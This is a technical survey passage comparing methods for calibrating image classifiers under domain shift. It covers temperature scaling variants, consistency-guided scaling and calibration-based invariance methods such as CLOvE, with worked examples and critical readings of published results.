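The papers above mostly compare their methods with a temperature fitted on clean source data. A benchmark by Roschewitz and colleagues shows that this comparison can be misleading. The team trained 420 networks on eight image tasks with realistic shifts, including wildlife cameras in new places, mammograms from new scanners, tissue slides with new stains, and DomainNet with photographs as the training style. They combined five training losses with ten methods for calibrating the networks after training.

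One of the calibrators was energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon designed for shifted data. It gives each image its own temperature using the "energy" of its logits:

$$F(x) = -\log\sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

Two predictions can have the same confidence but different energies. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the energies are −2.41 and −12.41. The method fits one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. It then lowers the temperature for images whose energy is typical of correct predictions and raises it for images whose energy is typical of wrong ones.

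Fitting the curves requires a small set of outliers, images that belong to none of the classes, so every prediction on them is wrong. For CIFAR-10, Kim and Kwon used 100 house-number images and 5,000 ordinary validation images. Averaged over clean and corrupted test images, one network's ECE was 12.90% without calibration, 9.30% with temperature scaling and 4.47% with energy-based scaling, although the temperature was fitted without the outliers.

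Roschewitz and colleagues gave every calibrator the same outliers, using photographs of textures even for medical tasks. There were about a tenth as many outliers as validation images. A single temperature fitted with these outliers was at least as good as energy-based scaling under shift, and it was the most consistent method across datasets. Once the analysis accounted for the outliers, there was no significant difference between the calibrators. The improvement came from the extra data, with no measurable benefit from the more complicated formula.

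Outliers probably help for the same reason as noise. If a network is right on 90% of its validation images, adding a tenth as many images on which it is always wrong lowers its accuracy on the calibration set to 82%. The lower accuracy favours a higher temperature, though the drop is much smaller than under Tomani's procedure, where accuracy falls to about 50%.

Another specialised method, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features are from those of known images. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides and had little effect on several other datasets.

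The benchmark did not include MD-TS, the perturbed temperature or the meta-set method, so it doesn't show whether several real domains help calibration more than a few texture photographs. Its results do make a temperature fitted with outliers a baseline that such methods should beat. None of the three 2026 papers discussed above reports that comparison.

On five of the eight datasets, methods that were better calibrated on shifted images tended to be worse calibrated on images like the training data, especially when they used outliers. The right choice of method therefore depends on how often shifts will occur. A hospital that rarely changes its scanners could lose more calibration on its everyday images than it gains on unusual ones.

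The advice on outliers reverses for ensembles. When the team averaged the predictions of three networks, outliers often made calibration worse on both shifted and ordinary images. Averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so a temperature raised by outliers may lower confidence too far. The best results under shift came from fine-tuning networks from foundation models and fitting an ordinary temperature to each before averaging.

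## A re-test on four image datasets: domain-aware methods against a pooled temperature

Gong's team and Yu's team each tested their own method on their own networks, so their results do not show how the two methods compare. In a 2024 AAAI paper introducing consistency-guided temperature scaling, Choi and colleagues ran both earlier methods on the same networks, together with a pooled temperature and the perturbed temperature. The large gains that MD-TS showed in 2022 mostly disappear in this comparison among the older methods.

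### One domain held out at a time

The re-test uses four datasets with four domains each. PACS has seven classes of object, in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS has five classes, in photographs from four older collections: Caltech, LabelMe, Pascal and Sun. Digits-DG combines handwritten digits (MNIST), the same digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), house numbers (SVHN) and computer-generated digits (SYN). The fourth dataset is Office-Home.

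For each held-out domain, the team trained a ResNet-18 on part of the images from the other three domains, fitted every calibrator on the remaining images from those domains, and measured ECE on the held-out domain. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over each dataset's four held-out domains and five runs, with 95% intervals.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
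| No calibration | 9.83 ± 0.45 | 16.93 ± 0.38 | 10.47 ± 0.21 | 12.55 ± 0.17 |
| Pooled temperature | 9.06 ± 0.47 | 14.00 ± 0.39 | 9.79 ± 0.19 | 11.08 ± 0.15 |
| MD-TS | 9.50 ± 0.88 | 13.08 ± 0.38 | 10.30 ± 0.42 | 10.85 ± 0.19 |
| Nearest cluster | 8.80 ± 0.44 | 13.73 ± 0.43 | 9.81 ± 0.16 | 10.96 ± 0.12 |
| Cluster regression | 8.81 ± 0.61 | 13.89 ± 0.51 | 10.23 ± 0.41 | 11.19 ± 0.18 |
| Oracle temperature | 3.60 ± 0.24 | 8.69 ± 0.19 | 3.05 ± 0.31 | 4.74 ± 0.11 |

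The three domain-aware methods and four datasets give twelve comparisons with the pooled temperature. The intervals don't overlap in only one of them, where MD-TS is better on VLCS by 0.92 points. A less strict test, which combines the two intervals as if the runs were independent, adds one more difference, with MD-TS worse on Office-Home by 0.51 ± 0.46 points. The other ten differences are all below half a point. A paired comparison on the same networks might detect some of them, but they would still be small.

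On VLCS, 71% of MD-TS's advantage comes from Caltech, where the pooled temperature makes calibration worse. ECE on Caltech is 2.31% without calibration, 5.38% with the pooled temperature and 2.78% with MD-TS. MD-TS mainly avoided a bad correction there, as the nearest-cluster method did on DomainNet's photographs.

All these methods also leave most of the error in place. The pooled temperature closes only 9% of the gap between no calibration and the oracle on Office-Home, 12% on PACS, 19% on Digits-DG and 36% on VLCS. In Gong and colleagues' results, it closes 39% of the gap on Office-Home and 61% on DomainNet. Something about the new set-up weakened the pooled temperature as well as the domain-aware methods.

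### When the classifier has already seen every calibration domain

The likely cause is that the training and calibration domains are the same, though this is an inference from the set-up that the paper does not test directly. A network trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches should be about equally overconfident on new images from each, so the three fitted temperatures should be close together and provide little information about how the correction should change for photographs.

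In the earlier example with one feature, domain A needed a temperature of 1.2 and domain B needed 2.0, so the fitted line gave 2.8 for a new domain at $z = 2$. Suppose instead that the network had trained on both domains and their temperatures were 1.20 and 1.25. The line becomes $T(z) = 1.2 + 0.05z$, which gives 1.3 at $z = 2$. For a logit gap of 2, the confidence is then 0.823, against 0.837 with a pooled temperature of 1.225. If the new domain really needs 2.8, the right confidence is 0.671, and both methods are too high by at least 15 percentage points.

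The overlap would weaken the pooled temperature too, because held-out images from the training domains cannot be used to measure how overconfident a network is on a new domain. This was the case for the earlier Office-Home networks trained on three styles.

The earlier experiments avoided this overlap. Gong's team kept the calibration domains out of training, as did Yu and colleagues for their microscope images and landmark photographs. Yu's ImageNet-C networks had been trained on ordinary photographs, so the corrupted calibration images were not in their training data. MD-TS made its largest gain on the microscope images.

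However, keeping the domains apart does not guarantee a gain. On Gong's version of Office-Home, neither cluster method beat the pooled temperature, and on the landmark photographs MD-TS gained little. Overlap can explain why a gain vanished, but even without overlap, a domain-aware method can help only if the new domain's features indicate which correction it needs.

The temperatures in the re-test can't have been quite identical either. On Office-Home's clip art, MD-TS had an ECE of 17.81%, worse than the pooled temperature (16.47%) and no calibration (17.14%), so it must have varied the temperature there in a way that did not help. Noise is another possible cause. PACS, for instance, has only about 10,000 images, and the calibrators get just the held-out part of three domains, yet the regression uses 512 features from a ResNet-18.

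### An experiment with separate domains

Choi and colleagues also ran an experiment on PACS that could have tested this explanation. They trained the network on one domain, calibrated it on two others and tested it on the fourth. The table gives ECE in percent for each test domain. The ensemble is Gong's average of the pooled, nearest-cluster and regression methods, and the last row is Choi's method, described below.

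| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cluster | 10.36 | 25.75 | 6.97 | 10.52 | 13.40 |
| Cluster regression | 11.33 | 22.96 | 5.97 | 12.82 | 13.27 |
| Ensemble | 11.00 | 22.15 | 6.86 | 11.89 | 12.98 |
| MD-TS | 14.80 | 20.11 | 8.27 | 12.10 | 13.82 |
| Consistency-guided | 9.91 | 14.59 | 11.01 | 12.84 | 12.09 |

If the overlap explanation is right, the domain-aware methods should now do better relative to a pooled temperature, but the experiment doesn't include one. It also has no uncalibrated result or intervals. Comparing these errors with those in the main experiment doesn't help, because training on one domain instead of three lowered accuracy from 77.95% to 50.20%.

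On cartoons, the ensemble had lower error than either cluster method. This could be because its remaining member, the pooled temperature, did better there than both of them, or because the two cluster methods erred in opposite directions. The first explanation would count against a benefit from clustering, even without overlap. The two explanations cannot be told apart from the published numbers, but they could have been if one more temperature had been fitted for each network.

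### Consistency-guided temperature scaling

Choi's alternative uses a single temperature instead of one for each domain. It estimates from the known domains how unstable the network's predictions are, and raises the temperature accordingly.

The idea came from an experiment on PACS. The team took test images from an unseen domain, changed the style of each one inside the network, and recorded how much the logits varied. They then repeated this, adding random noise to the content instead of changing the style. In both cases, images whose predictions varied more had a higher ECE. Reliability diagrams showed that predictions for the most variable 5% of images tended to be overconfident.

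"Style" and "content" have exact meanings here. An early layer of the network turns an image into a stack of maps, or channels, each of which records where some simple pattern appears. Let $u_i$ be the values in one channel for image $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. These two numbers, taken over all channels, are the image's style. Its content is what remains after standardising:

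$$c_i = \frac{u_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

To give image $i$ the style of image $j$, one computes $\sigma_j c_i + \mu_j$. For example, if a channel of image $i$ has the values 1 and 3, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so its content is −1 and +1. If that channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in image $j$, the new values are 6 and 14. The pattern stays in the same place, but its overall strength and contrast now come from image $j$.

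The method has five steps:

1. Take two held-out images $i$ and $j$ of the same class from the known domains.
2. Run both through the first block of the network and split their features into style and content.
3. Build two artificial sets of features, one with the content of $i$ and the style of $j$, and the other with the style of $i$ and the content of $j$. Run both through the rest of the network.
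4. Compare the resulting class probabilities, $q^{\text{style}}$ and $q^{\text{content}}$, with the ordinary prediction for image $i$ at temperature $T$, written $p_i(T)$:

$$L_{\text{style}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_i(T)\,\|\,q^{\text{style}}\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{content}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_i(T)\,\|\,q^{\text{content}}\bigr)$$

5. Choose the one temperature that minimises the average of

$$L = L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{style}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{content}}$$

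Here $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the usual log loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are the same. The team sets the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately for each dataset, using validation data from the known domains.

In the published formulas, the temperature $T$ applies only to the ordinary prediction. If $T$ divided both sets of logits, a very large $T$ would make every prediction uniform and bring both consistency losses to zero, whatever the images looked like.

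Suppose a two-class network's original logits differ by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.953. If the swap leaves the gap at 3, the consistency loss is lowest at $T = 1$. If the swap reduces the gap to 1.5, for a confidence of 0.818, the loss is lowest at $T = 2$. If the swap changes the predicted class, no temperature can make the two predictions agree, and the loss keeps falling as $T$ grows. Only the ordinary log loss then limits $T$. A network whose predictions depend heavily on style therefore gets a high temperature, even if it is accurate on its training domains.

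This partly avoids the overlap problem, because the mixed features differ from anything in the validation set. But the final calibrator is still a single number applied to every image. It ignores how unstable a particular image's prediction is, although that instability motivated the method.

### Better on hard targets, worse on easy ones

Consistency-guided scaling has the lowest average ECE of any method that uses no target data on all four datasets: 4.31% on PACS, 12.90% on VLCS, 4.75% on Office-Home and 6.53% on Digits-DG. It clearly improves on the pooled temperature on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, by 4.5 to 5.1 points. On VLCS, the improvement is 1.1 points and the intervals overlap slightly. Consistency-guided scaling also leads MD-TS by only 0.18 points on VLCS, well within the intervals.

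The averages hide some losses. The next table gives ECE for each held-out domain.

| Held-out domain | No calibration | Pooled | Perturbed | Consistency-guided | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: paintings | 11.07 | 9.70 | 8.24 | 3.20 | 3.82 |
| PACS: cartoons | 12.32 | 11.30 | 6.33 | 3.05 | 5.34 |
| PACS: photographs | 1.30 | 1.01 | 15.70 | 8.59 | 1.15 |
| PACS: sketches | 14.62 | 14.21 | 6.49 | 2.38 | 4.07 |
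| VLCS: Caltech | 2.31 | 5.38 | 18.30 | 11.30 | 2.15 |
| VLCS: LabelMe | 32.01 | 29.03 | 23.84 | 24.09 | 15.10 |
| VLCS: Pascal | 12.68 | 7.01 | 9.04 | 6.01 | 6.96 |
| VLCS: Sun | 20.71 | 14.57 | 9.32 | 10.18 | 10.53 |
| Office-Home: art | 12.22 | 11.41 | 7.52 | 4.56 | 3.07 |
| Office-Home: clip art | 17.14 | 16.47 | 10.66 | 8.33 | 4.26 |
| Office-Home: product pictures | 6.27 | 5.54 | 2.96 | 3.24 | 2.28 |
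| Office-Home: photographs | 6.25 | 5.75 | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.59 |
| Digits-DG: MNIST | 1.65 | 1.13 | 7.88 | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Digits-DG: MNIST-M | 23.64 | 21.21 | 4.98 | 12.50 | 6.04 |
| Digits-DG: SVHN | 18.10 | 16.60 | 4.68 | 9.68 | 6.77 |
| Digits-DG: SYN | 6.79 | 5.38 | 11.73 | 1.89 | 4.64 |

The new method beats the pooled temperature on 13 of the 16 domains. It has a higher calibration error on PACS photographs (8.59% against 1.01%), Caltech (11.30% against 5.38%) and MNIST (2.05% against 1.13%). On these three domains, the uncalibrated network was already within 2.5% of perfect calibration. On every other domain, the uncalibrated error was above 6%, and raising the temperature helped.

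Choi and colleagues attribute the problem with photographs to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which makes photographs familiar even when PACS supplies none. A temperature that suits sketches then makes the network underconfident on photographs. The method can't detect this before deployment because it sets the temperature without using any images from the new domain. The trade-off is worthwhile only if new domains are hard often enough. Three of the four PACS domains are hard, so the average looks excellent.

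The perturbed temperature has the same weakness more severely, with an ECE of 15.70% on PACS photographs and 18.30% on Caltech. But it beats the consistency-guided method on five domains, by a wide margin on MNIST-M and SVHN. Both methods use one temperature for every image and set it higher than the value that fits the validation images best. Their results differ mostly because they raise it by different amounts.

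An ablation in the same paper also suggests this. It includes a simpler version of the method that swaps no features and only penalises differences between the predictions for two images of the same class.

| Added to the log loss | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Digits-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled temperature) | 9.06 | 14.00 | 9.79 | 11.08 |
| Agreement within a class, no swaps | 6.27 | 13.70 | 5.25 | 6.96 |
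| Style loss only | 5.09 | 13.10 | 5.51 | 6.82 |
| Content loss only | 5.47 | 13.19 | 5.36 | 7.13 |
| Both losses | 4.31 | 12.90 | 4.75 | 6.53 |

The simpler version achieves about 90% of the full method's gain on Office-Home and Digits-DG, 59% on PACS and 27% on VLCS, so swapping styles adds little on the first two datasets. Choi and colleagues also read the ablation as evidence that style matters more on PACS and Digits-DG, and content more on Office-Home. This evidence is weak, because the differences between the two losses are below 0.4 points and are reported without intervals. A temperature fitted with a few outlier images, which did well in the benchmark by Roschewitz and colleagues, would have been a useful further baseline.

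On six domains the consistency-guided temperature has a lower ECE than the oracle, though both methods use a single temperature. This is possible because the oracle minimises log loss on the test images, and the temperature with the lowest log loss need not have the lowest ECE. The paper's tables report only ECE, so they don't show how close the new method comes to the oracle on log loss.

The experiment with separate domains also supports the method less than its average suggests. Its average error of 12.09% is the lowest of the five, but only because of its result on cartoons. Over the other three domains it averages 11.25%, compared with 9.28% for the nearest cluster, 9.92% for the ensemble and 10.04% for cluster regression. On photographs it has the highest error of the five.

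### Who ran the baselines

Choi's team ran the older methods to show that their new one does better. They had more reason to tune their own method carefully than the others, so an outside team might find a smaller margin. This concern applies much less to the comparison between MD-TS, clustering and the pooled temperature, since all three were competitors to the new method. The choice of overlapping domains may have put the domain-aware methods at a disadvantage, but that choice is common in work on domain generalisation and the team did not hide it.

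Gong and colleagues trained and calibrated networks on three Office-Home styles, and their results provide a rough outside check on part of the baseline. Their ECE on clip art was 16.01%, close to the 16.47% that Choi's team found with a pooled temperature. The other styles agree less well; on art, for example, Gong's team found 5.64% and Choi's team found 11.41%. Both teams found large errors on clip art, but the average error depends on details of training.

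No independent team appears to have repeated the full comparison. Later papers on calibration under shift tend to use other methods for comparison. *Expectation Consistency Loss*, for instance, lists TransCal, PseudoCal and weighted temperature scaling as related methods, but not MD-TS, clustering or consistency-guided scaling. Choi's team abbreviates its method as CTS, but in *Consistency Calibration* (2024) CTS stands for class-based temperature scaling, an unrelated method, so the CTS results there are not a replication.

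*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study in design, but it tests a way to choose among saved versions of a network instead of fitting a calibrator. It covers 540 training runs on PACS, Office-Home and a set of wildlife photographs, each with one domain left out of training. Among versions whose accuracy on the known domains was within half a percentage point of the best, the team chose the one with the most reliable probabilities on those domains. Over the 360 runs on Office-Home and the wildlife photographs, this lowered log loss on the unseen domain by 0.03 on average. Held-out data from the training domains thus carry a little information about a new domain.

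The Office-Home networks in that study had far more to gain from a temperature. Liu and colleagues report an average log loss of 4.27 before selection and 4.24 after it. Giving all 65 classes the same probability would produce a lower loss, $\ln 65 \approx 4.17$, even though the networks were right about 61% of the time.

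## Calibration on every training domain as a guard against spurious correlations

Most of the methods so far correct a classifier's confidence without changing its predictions. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) instead look for one predictor that is calibrated in every training domain at once, and they treat failure as a sign that the predictor may rely on spurious correlations. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of such patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the model probably relies on something whose link to illness differs between the two. If 90% are ill at both, there is more reason to expect the same at a third hospital.

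### Spurious correlations and invariant classifiers

Wald and colleagues give the example of predicting lung cancer from health records. Smoking causes the disease, and its effect is the same at every hospital. The disease in turn causes infections that show up on X-rays, and these also look the same everywhere. Marks that technicians put on X-rays, however, may correlate with cancer at one hospital but not at another.

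Let $Y$ be the label, $E$ the domain and $\Phi(X)$ the information that a model extracts from an input $X$. $\Phi(X)$ contains a spurious correlation if $Y$ still depends on $E$ once $\Phi(X)$ is known. In the example, a doctor who knows only the technician's mark would change their risk estimate after learning which hospital the X-ray came from.

A classifier $f$ that outputs a probability is invariant if each output goes with the same frequency of positives in every training domain:

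$$E[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, E=i] = E[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, E=j]$$

for every value $\alpha$ that $f$ produces in both domains $i$ and $j$. Calibration in both domains requires in addition that the two sides equal $\alpha$, so a classifier that is calibrated in every training domain is also invariant. A lemma by Wald and colleagues covers the other direction. If a classifier is invariant, a single function $g$ can turn its outputs into probabilities that are calibrated in all training domains, and the squared error doesn't rise in any of them. For example, if 70% of the inputs with an output of 0.8 are positive in every domain, $g$ replaces 0.8 with 0.7. If the figure is 90% in one domain and 70% in another, no single replacement works.

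As noted earlier, a constant predictor can be perfectly calibrated and useless, so any method based on this idea also has to reward accuracy.

### Two bits, shape and colour

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-bit simplification of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. One bit represents the digit's shape and the other its colour. The two labels are equally common, and the bits are independent given the label. Shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour does so 90% of the time in domain A, 80% in domain B and only 10% in an unseen domain.

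The most accurate predictor on the merged data from A and B always follows colour, and it is more confident when shape agrees. In domain A, for example, both bits are right with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$ and both are wrong with probability $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$, so when they agree they are right $0.675/0.7 = 96.4\%$ of the time.

| Predictor | Confidence | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy in the unseen domain |
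|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour, shape agrees | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.250 |
| Follows colour, shape disagrees | 0.654 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 0.036 |
| Follows shape only | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The colour-following predictor is right 85% of the time on the training domains and 10% of the time on the unseen one. Its ECE is 0 on the merged data but 0.043 when measured per domain, so checking each domain separately exposes the reliance on colour before the predictor is tested on the unseen domain. However, the size of the calibration error is a poor guide to how far accuracy will fall, since an error of about four percentage points here precedes a 75-point drop.

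Kamath and colleagues prove that any two domains are enough in this model, provided colour is not equally reliable in both. The only predictors invariant on both domains are then the one that uses shape alone and the constant one.

They wrote the paper to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. Because this is hard to compute, the practical version, IRMv1, multiplies all outputs by a common factor and penalises the model if changing that factor would lower the loss in some domain. This imposes one condition per domain, whereas calibration imposes one for every confidence value in each domain.

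The difference matters when shape is 90% reliable and colour is 80% reliable in the first training domain and 75% in the second. With a very strong IRMv1 penalty, the best solution follows shape with a confidence of 0.978 when colour agrees and 0.647 when it disagrees. Its accuracies in the first training domain are 0.973 and 0.692, so it is slightly overconfident when colour agrees and underconfident when it disagrees. These errors cancel in the penalty, but a check of calibration at each confidence level would have ruled the predictor out. In an unseen domain where colour is right 10% of the time, its squared loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone.

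Measurements on real images also cast doubt on IRMv1. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, measured how much ECE varies between domains, since a model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere is still invariant. The variance of ECE (in percent), averaged over PACS, VLCS and a set of rotated digits, was 13.4 with ordinary training, 31.1 with IRMv1, and 9.4 with a variant that also compresses the features. But equal ECEs are weak evidence of invariance, because a model that is overconfident by 0.1 in one domain and underconfident by 0.1 in another has the same ECE in both. Yoshida and Naganuma assume that their networks are overconfident in every domain, which would rule out this case.

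### How many domains are enough

Wald and colleagues prove their main theorem for linear classifiers and normally distributed features. Some features are stable, with the same distribution given the label in every domain. The other $d_{sp}$ features are spurious, and their means and covariances change from domain to domain. If a linear classifier is calibrated on $k$ training domains, with

$$k > 2\,d_{sp},$$

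and the domains are in "general position", its weights on all spurious features are zero. It is then calibrated in every other domain of this kind too. General position rules out coincidences between the domains, which have probability zero if their covariances vary at random.

An example with one spurious feature $x$ shows why two domains may not be enough. Let the two classes be equally common, and let $x$ be normally distributed in domain $i$ with mean $\mu_i$ among positives, mean $-\mu_i$ among negatives, and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in both classes. The log-odds of a positive given $x$ are then $2\mu_i x/\sigma_i^2$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1 in the first domain and both 2 in the second, the log-odds are $2x$ in each. A classifier that uses these log-odds, and so relies on $x$ alone, is therefore calibrated in both domains. It gives an input with $x=1$ a 0.88 probability of being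 positive. In a third domain with $\mu=-1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the log-odds are $-2x$, and only 12% of inputs with $x=1$ are positive.

When the classifier also uses stable features, calibration in every domain requires

$$\frac{a + w\mu_i}{c + w^2\sigma_i^2} = t \quad \text{for all } i,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the spurious feature, $a$ and $c$ are the contributions of the stable features, and $t$ is some constant. Solving for $\mu_i$ gives

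$$\mu_i = t w\,\sigma_i^2 + \frac{tc-a}{w}$$

If we plot each domain as a point with coordinates $\sigma_i^2$ and $\mu_i$, a classifier that uses the spurious feature can be calibrated on every domain only if all the points lie on one straight line. This condition always holds for two domains but generally fails for three.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the number of domains it requires is hard to reach for real models. Four training hospitals would be enough for one spurious feature and two features would require five, but an image network has hundreds or thousands of features. Wald and colleagues describe the theory more as a motivation for their methods than as a justification.

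The number of domains also matters less than how they differ. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, stresses that IRM works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training domains. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds, for a similar linear model, that some combination of features can stay nearly the same across domains even when each feature differs greatly. For example, if every training hospital marks its X-rays the same way, checking calibration on those hospitals cannot reveal that a model relies on the marks.

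Finite data add another difficulty. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit domains with an invariant predictor and shifted their parameters by at most 0.005, as random sampling might. Only the constant predictor then satisfied the strict form of the IRMv1 condition. Any practical method has to allow small differences between domains, so it will also allow some reliance on weakly spurious features.

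### From choosing a model to changing the loss

Wald and colleagues propose several ways to use the idea. The simplest is to train many models, discard those whose accuracy on held-out data from the training domains is below a threshold, and keep the remaining model with the lowest average ECE across those domains. They recalibrate every candidate before computing ECE, because a model with badly scaled outputs may still be invariant.

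They tested this on 300 networks trained on Colored MNIST. As in the two-bit example, colour reliability was 90% and 80% in the training domains and 10% in the test domain. The network with the best validation accuracy was right on 85.4% of the training domains' images and 11.0% of the test images. With an accuracy threshold a little below 75%, applying the ECE rule selected a network with 65.0% accuracy on the test domain. The benefit dropped sharply for thresholds above 75%, which is the accuracy that shape alone can reach and which a user would not know in advance.

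The next tool is isotonic regression. Fitting its non-decreasing curve $z$ on the merged validation data gives what Wald and colleagues call naive calibration, the isotonic counterpart of a pooled temperature. Their "robust" version instead minimises the squared error in the worst domain:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \max_{e} \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i}\bigr)^2$$

where $f_{e,i}$ is the model's output for example $i$ of domain $e$, and $N_e$ is the number of examples there. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

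The robust version is meant to limit the worst miscalibration in any domain, but squared error also includes the unpredictability of the labels. In the earlier example, the model always outputs 0.8, and 90% of cases are positive in domain A and 70% in domain B. The squared error is $(z-0.9)^2+0.09$ in A and $(z-0.7)^2+0.21$ in B. The pooled curve gives $z=0.8$, which is wrong by 0.1 in each domain. For any $z$ above 0.5 the error is larger in B, so the robust curve gives $z=0.7$, which is perfect in B but wrong by 0.2 in A, twice the pooled curve's worst miscalibration. The robust version thus favours the domain whose labels are hardest to predict, which may not be the domain with the worst calibration.

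The most ambitious tool, calibration loss over environments (CLOvE), changes the training itself. It adds a calibration penalty for each domain to the usual loss:

$$\sum_{e} \ell^e(f) + \lambda \sum_{e} \frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j \in D_e}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j)$$

Here $\ell^e$ is the ordinary loss in domain $e$, $p_i$ is the model's confidence on example $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, and $m_e$ is the number of examples. The kernel $k(p_i,p_j)=e^{-2.5(p_i-p_j)^2}$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. The penalty rises when examples with similar confidence have confidence errors in the same direction. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the model is calibrated in every domain. The inner sum is a smooth measure of calibration that Aviral Kumar and colleagues earlier proposed for a single domain.

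This kernel still gives a weight of 0.67 to a pair with confidences of 0.5 and 0.9. Overconfidence at one level can therefore offset much of the penalty for underconfidence at another, but never all of it.

In the two-bit model, the penalty is zero only for the shape-only predictor and the constant one. Results with real digit images were more mixed. CLOvE came close to the invariant solution when colour was the stable feature and shape the spurious one. When shape was the stable feature and predicted the label 95% of the time, the network misread digits about as often as shape failed to predict the label. Wald and colleagues report that this made the exact solution difficult to find.

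### Accuracy gains on WILDS

Wald and colleagues used four datasets from WILDS, a collection with realistic shifts between domains. In FMoW, the model identifies the type of building or land use in satellite images. Its score is its accuracy in the worst of five world regions, on images from later years than the training images. In Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a tissue image contains a tumour, training on images from four hospitals and being tested on images from a fifth. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the domains are comments that mention particular demographic groups. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over four runs for networks with ordinary training.

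| Dataset | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst region | 32.63 ± 1.6 | 33.09 ± 2.1 | 37.19 ± 3.5 | 44.16 ± 1.8 |
| Camelyon17, unseen hospital | 66.66 ± 14.4 | 71.23 ± 8.9 | 71.22 ± 8.6 | 75.75 ± 4.9 |
| CivilComments | 63.65 ± 2.6 | 76.98 ± 0.5 | 78.99 ± 0.8 | 80.39 ± 0.7 |

All these figures are accuracies. The paper gives no ECE for the unseen domains, so it doesn't show whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time at the fifth hospital.

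Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression can change accuracy, because it can move a probability across 0.5. If only 45% of the patches with an output of 0.6 contain a tumour, the isotonic curve maps 0.6 to 0.45 and the prediction changes from "tumour" to "no tumour". This moves the decision threshold, and accuracy at a new hospital improves if the old threshold was wrong there in the same direction.

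Pooling the domains accounts for 80% of CLOvE's gain on CivilComments, half of its gain on Camelyon17 and 4% of its gain on FMoW. Moving from pooled to robust isotonic regression adds 2.0 points on CivilComments, nothing on Camelyon17 and 4.1 points on FMoW. CivilComments is also an easier test of transfer, because the same demographic groups appear in training and testing.

The Camelyon17 results vary too much between runs to settle much. Accuracy across the four original networks has a standard deviation of 14.4 points, which is larger than CLOvE's gain of 9.1 points. When the original networks were trained with IRM, their accuracy was 70.87%, compared with 73.25% after pooled isotonic regression and 73.95% after CLOvE, with standard deviations between 6 and 7 points. On FMoW, the gain of 11.5 points is far larger than the variation between runs, and it also appeared when the original network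 was trained in two other ways.

A more serious question is how much of CLOvE's gain on FMoW, where it reached 44.16%, comes from calibration and how much from more training on more data. To apply CLOvE, the team kept the network's features and trained a new classifier with three hidden layers on the labelled validation data, which the original network had not been trained on. The isotonic methods had the same data but could fit only a curve. The right control would be the new classifier trained on the same data without the calibration penalty, just as a pooled temperature is the control for MD-TS. The published tables don't include that result, so we can't separate the two effects.

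Wald and colleagues also changed the data splits so that the validation data would cover several domains. They trained their Camelyon17 networks on data from four hospitals, one more than in the standard version, so these results are not comparable with other published WILDS scores.

### Independent tests of pooled calibration and ECE-based selection

In *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Liu (2022) tested the two simplest tools on artificial data that follow the theorem's model. Liu tested pooled isotonic regression on 200 datasets, each with four training domains, four unseen domains, four stable features and four spurious ones. Accuracy on the unseen domains rose by 3.2 points for logistic regression, 2.1 for a linear support vector machine, 1.5 for a neural network and 0.5 for AdaBoost. It did not change significantly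 for decision trees, random forests or naive Bayes.

AUROC also rose, by 0.038 for logistic regression, which is hard to explain by recalibration. A non-decreasing curve cannot reverse the order of two cases, so it can change AUROC only by creating ties. The software function Liu used can also refit the classifier on several splits of the data and average the results, which may account for part of the gain in both measures.

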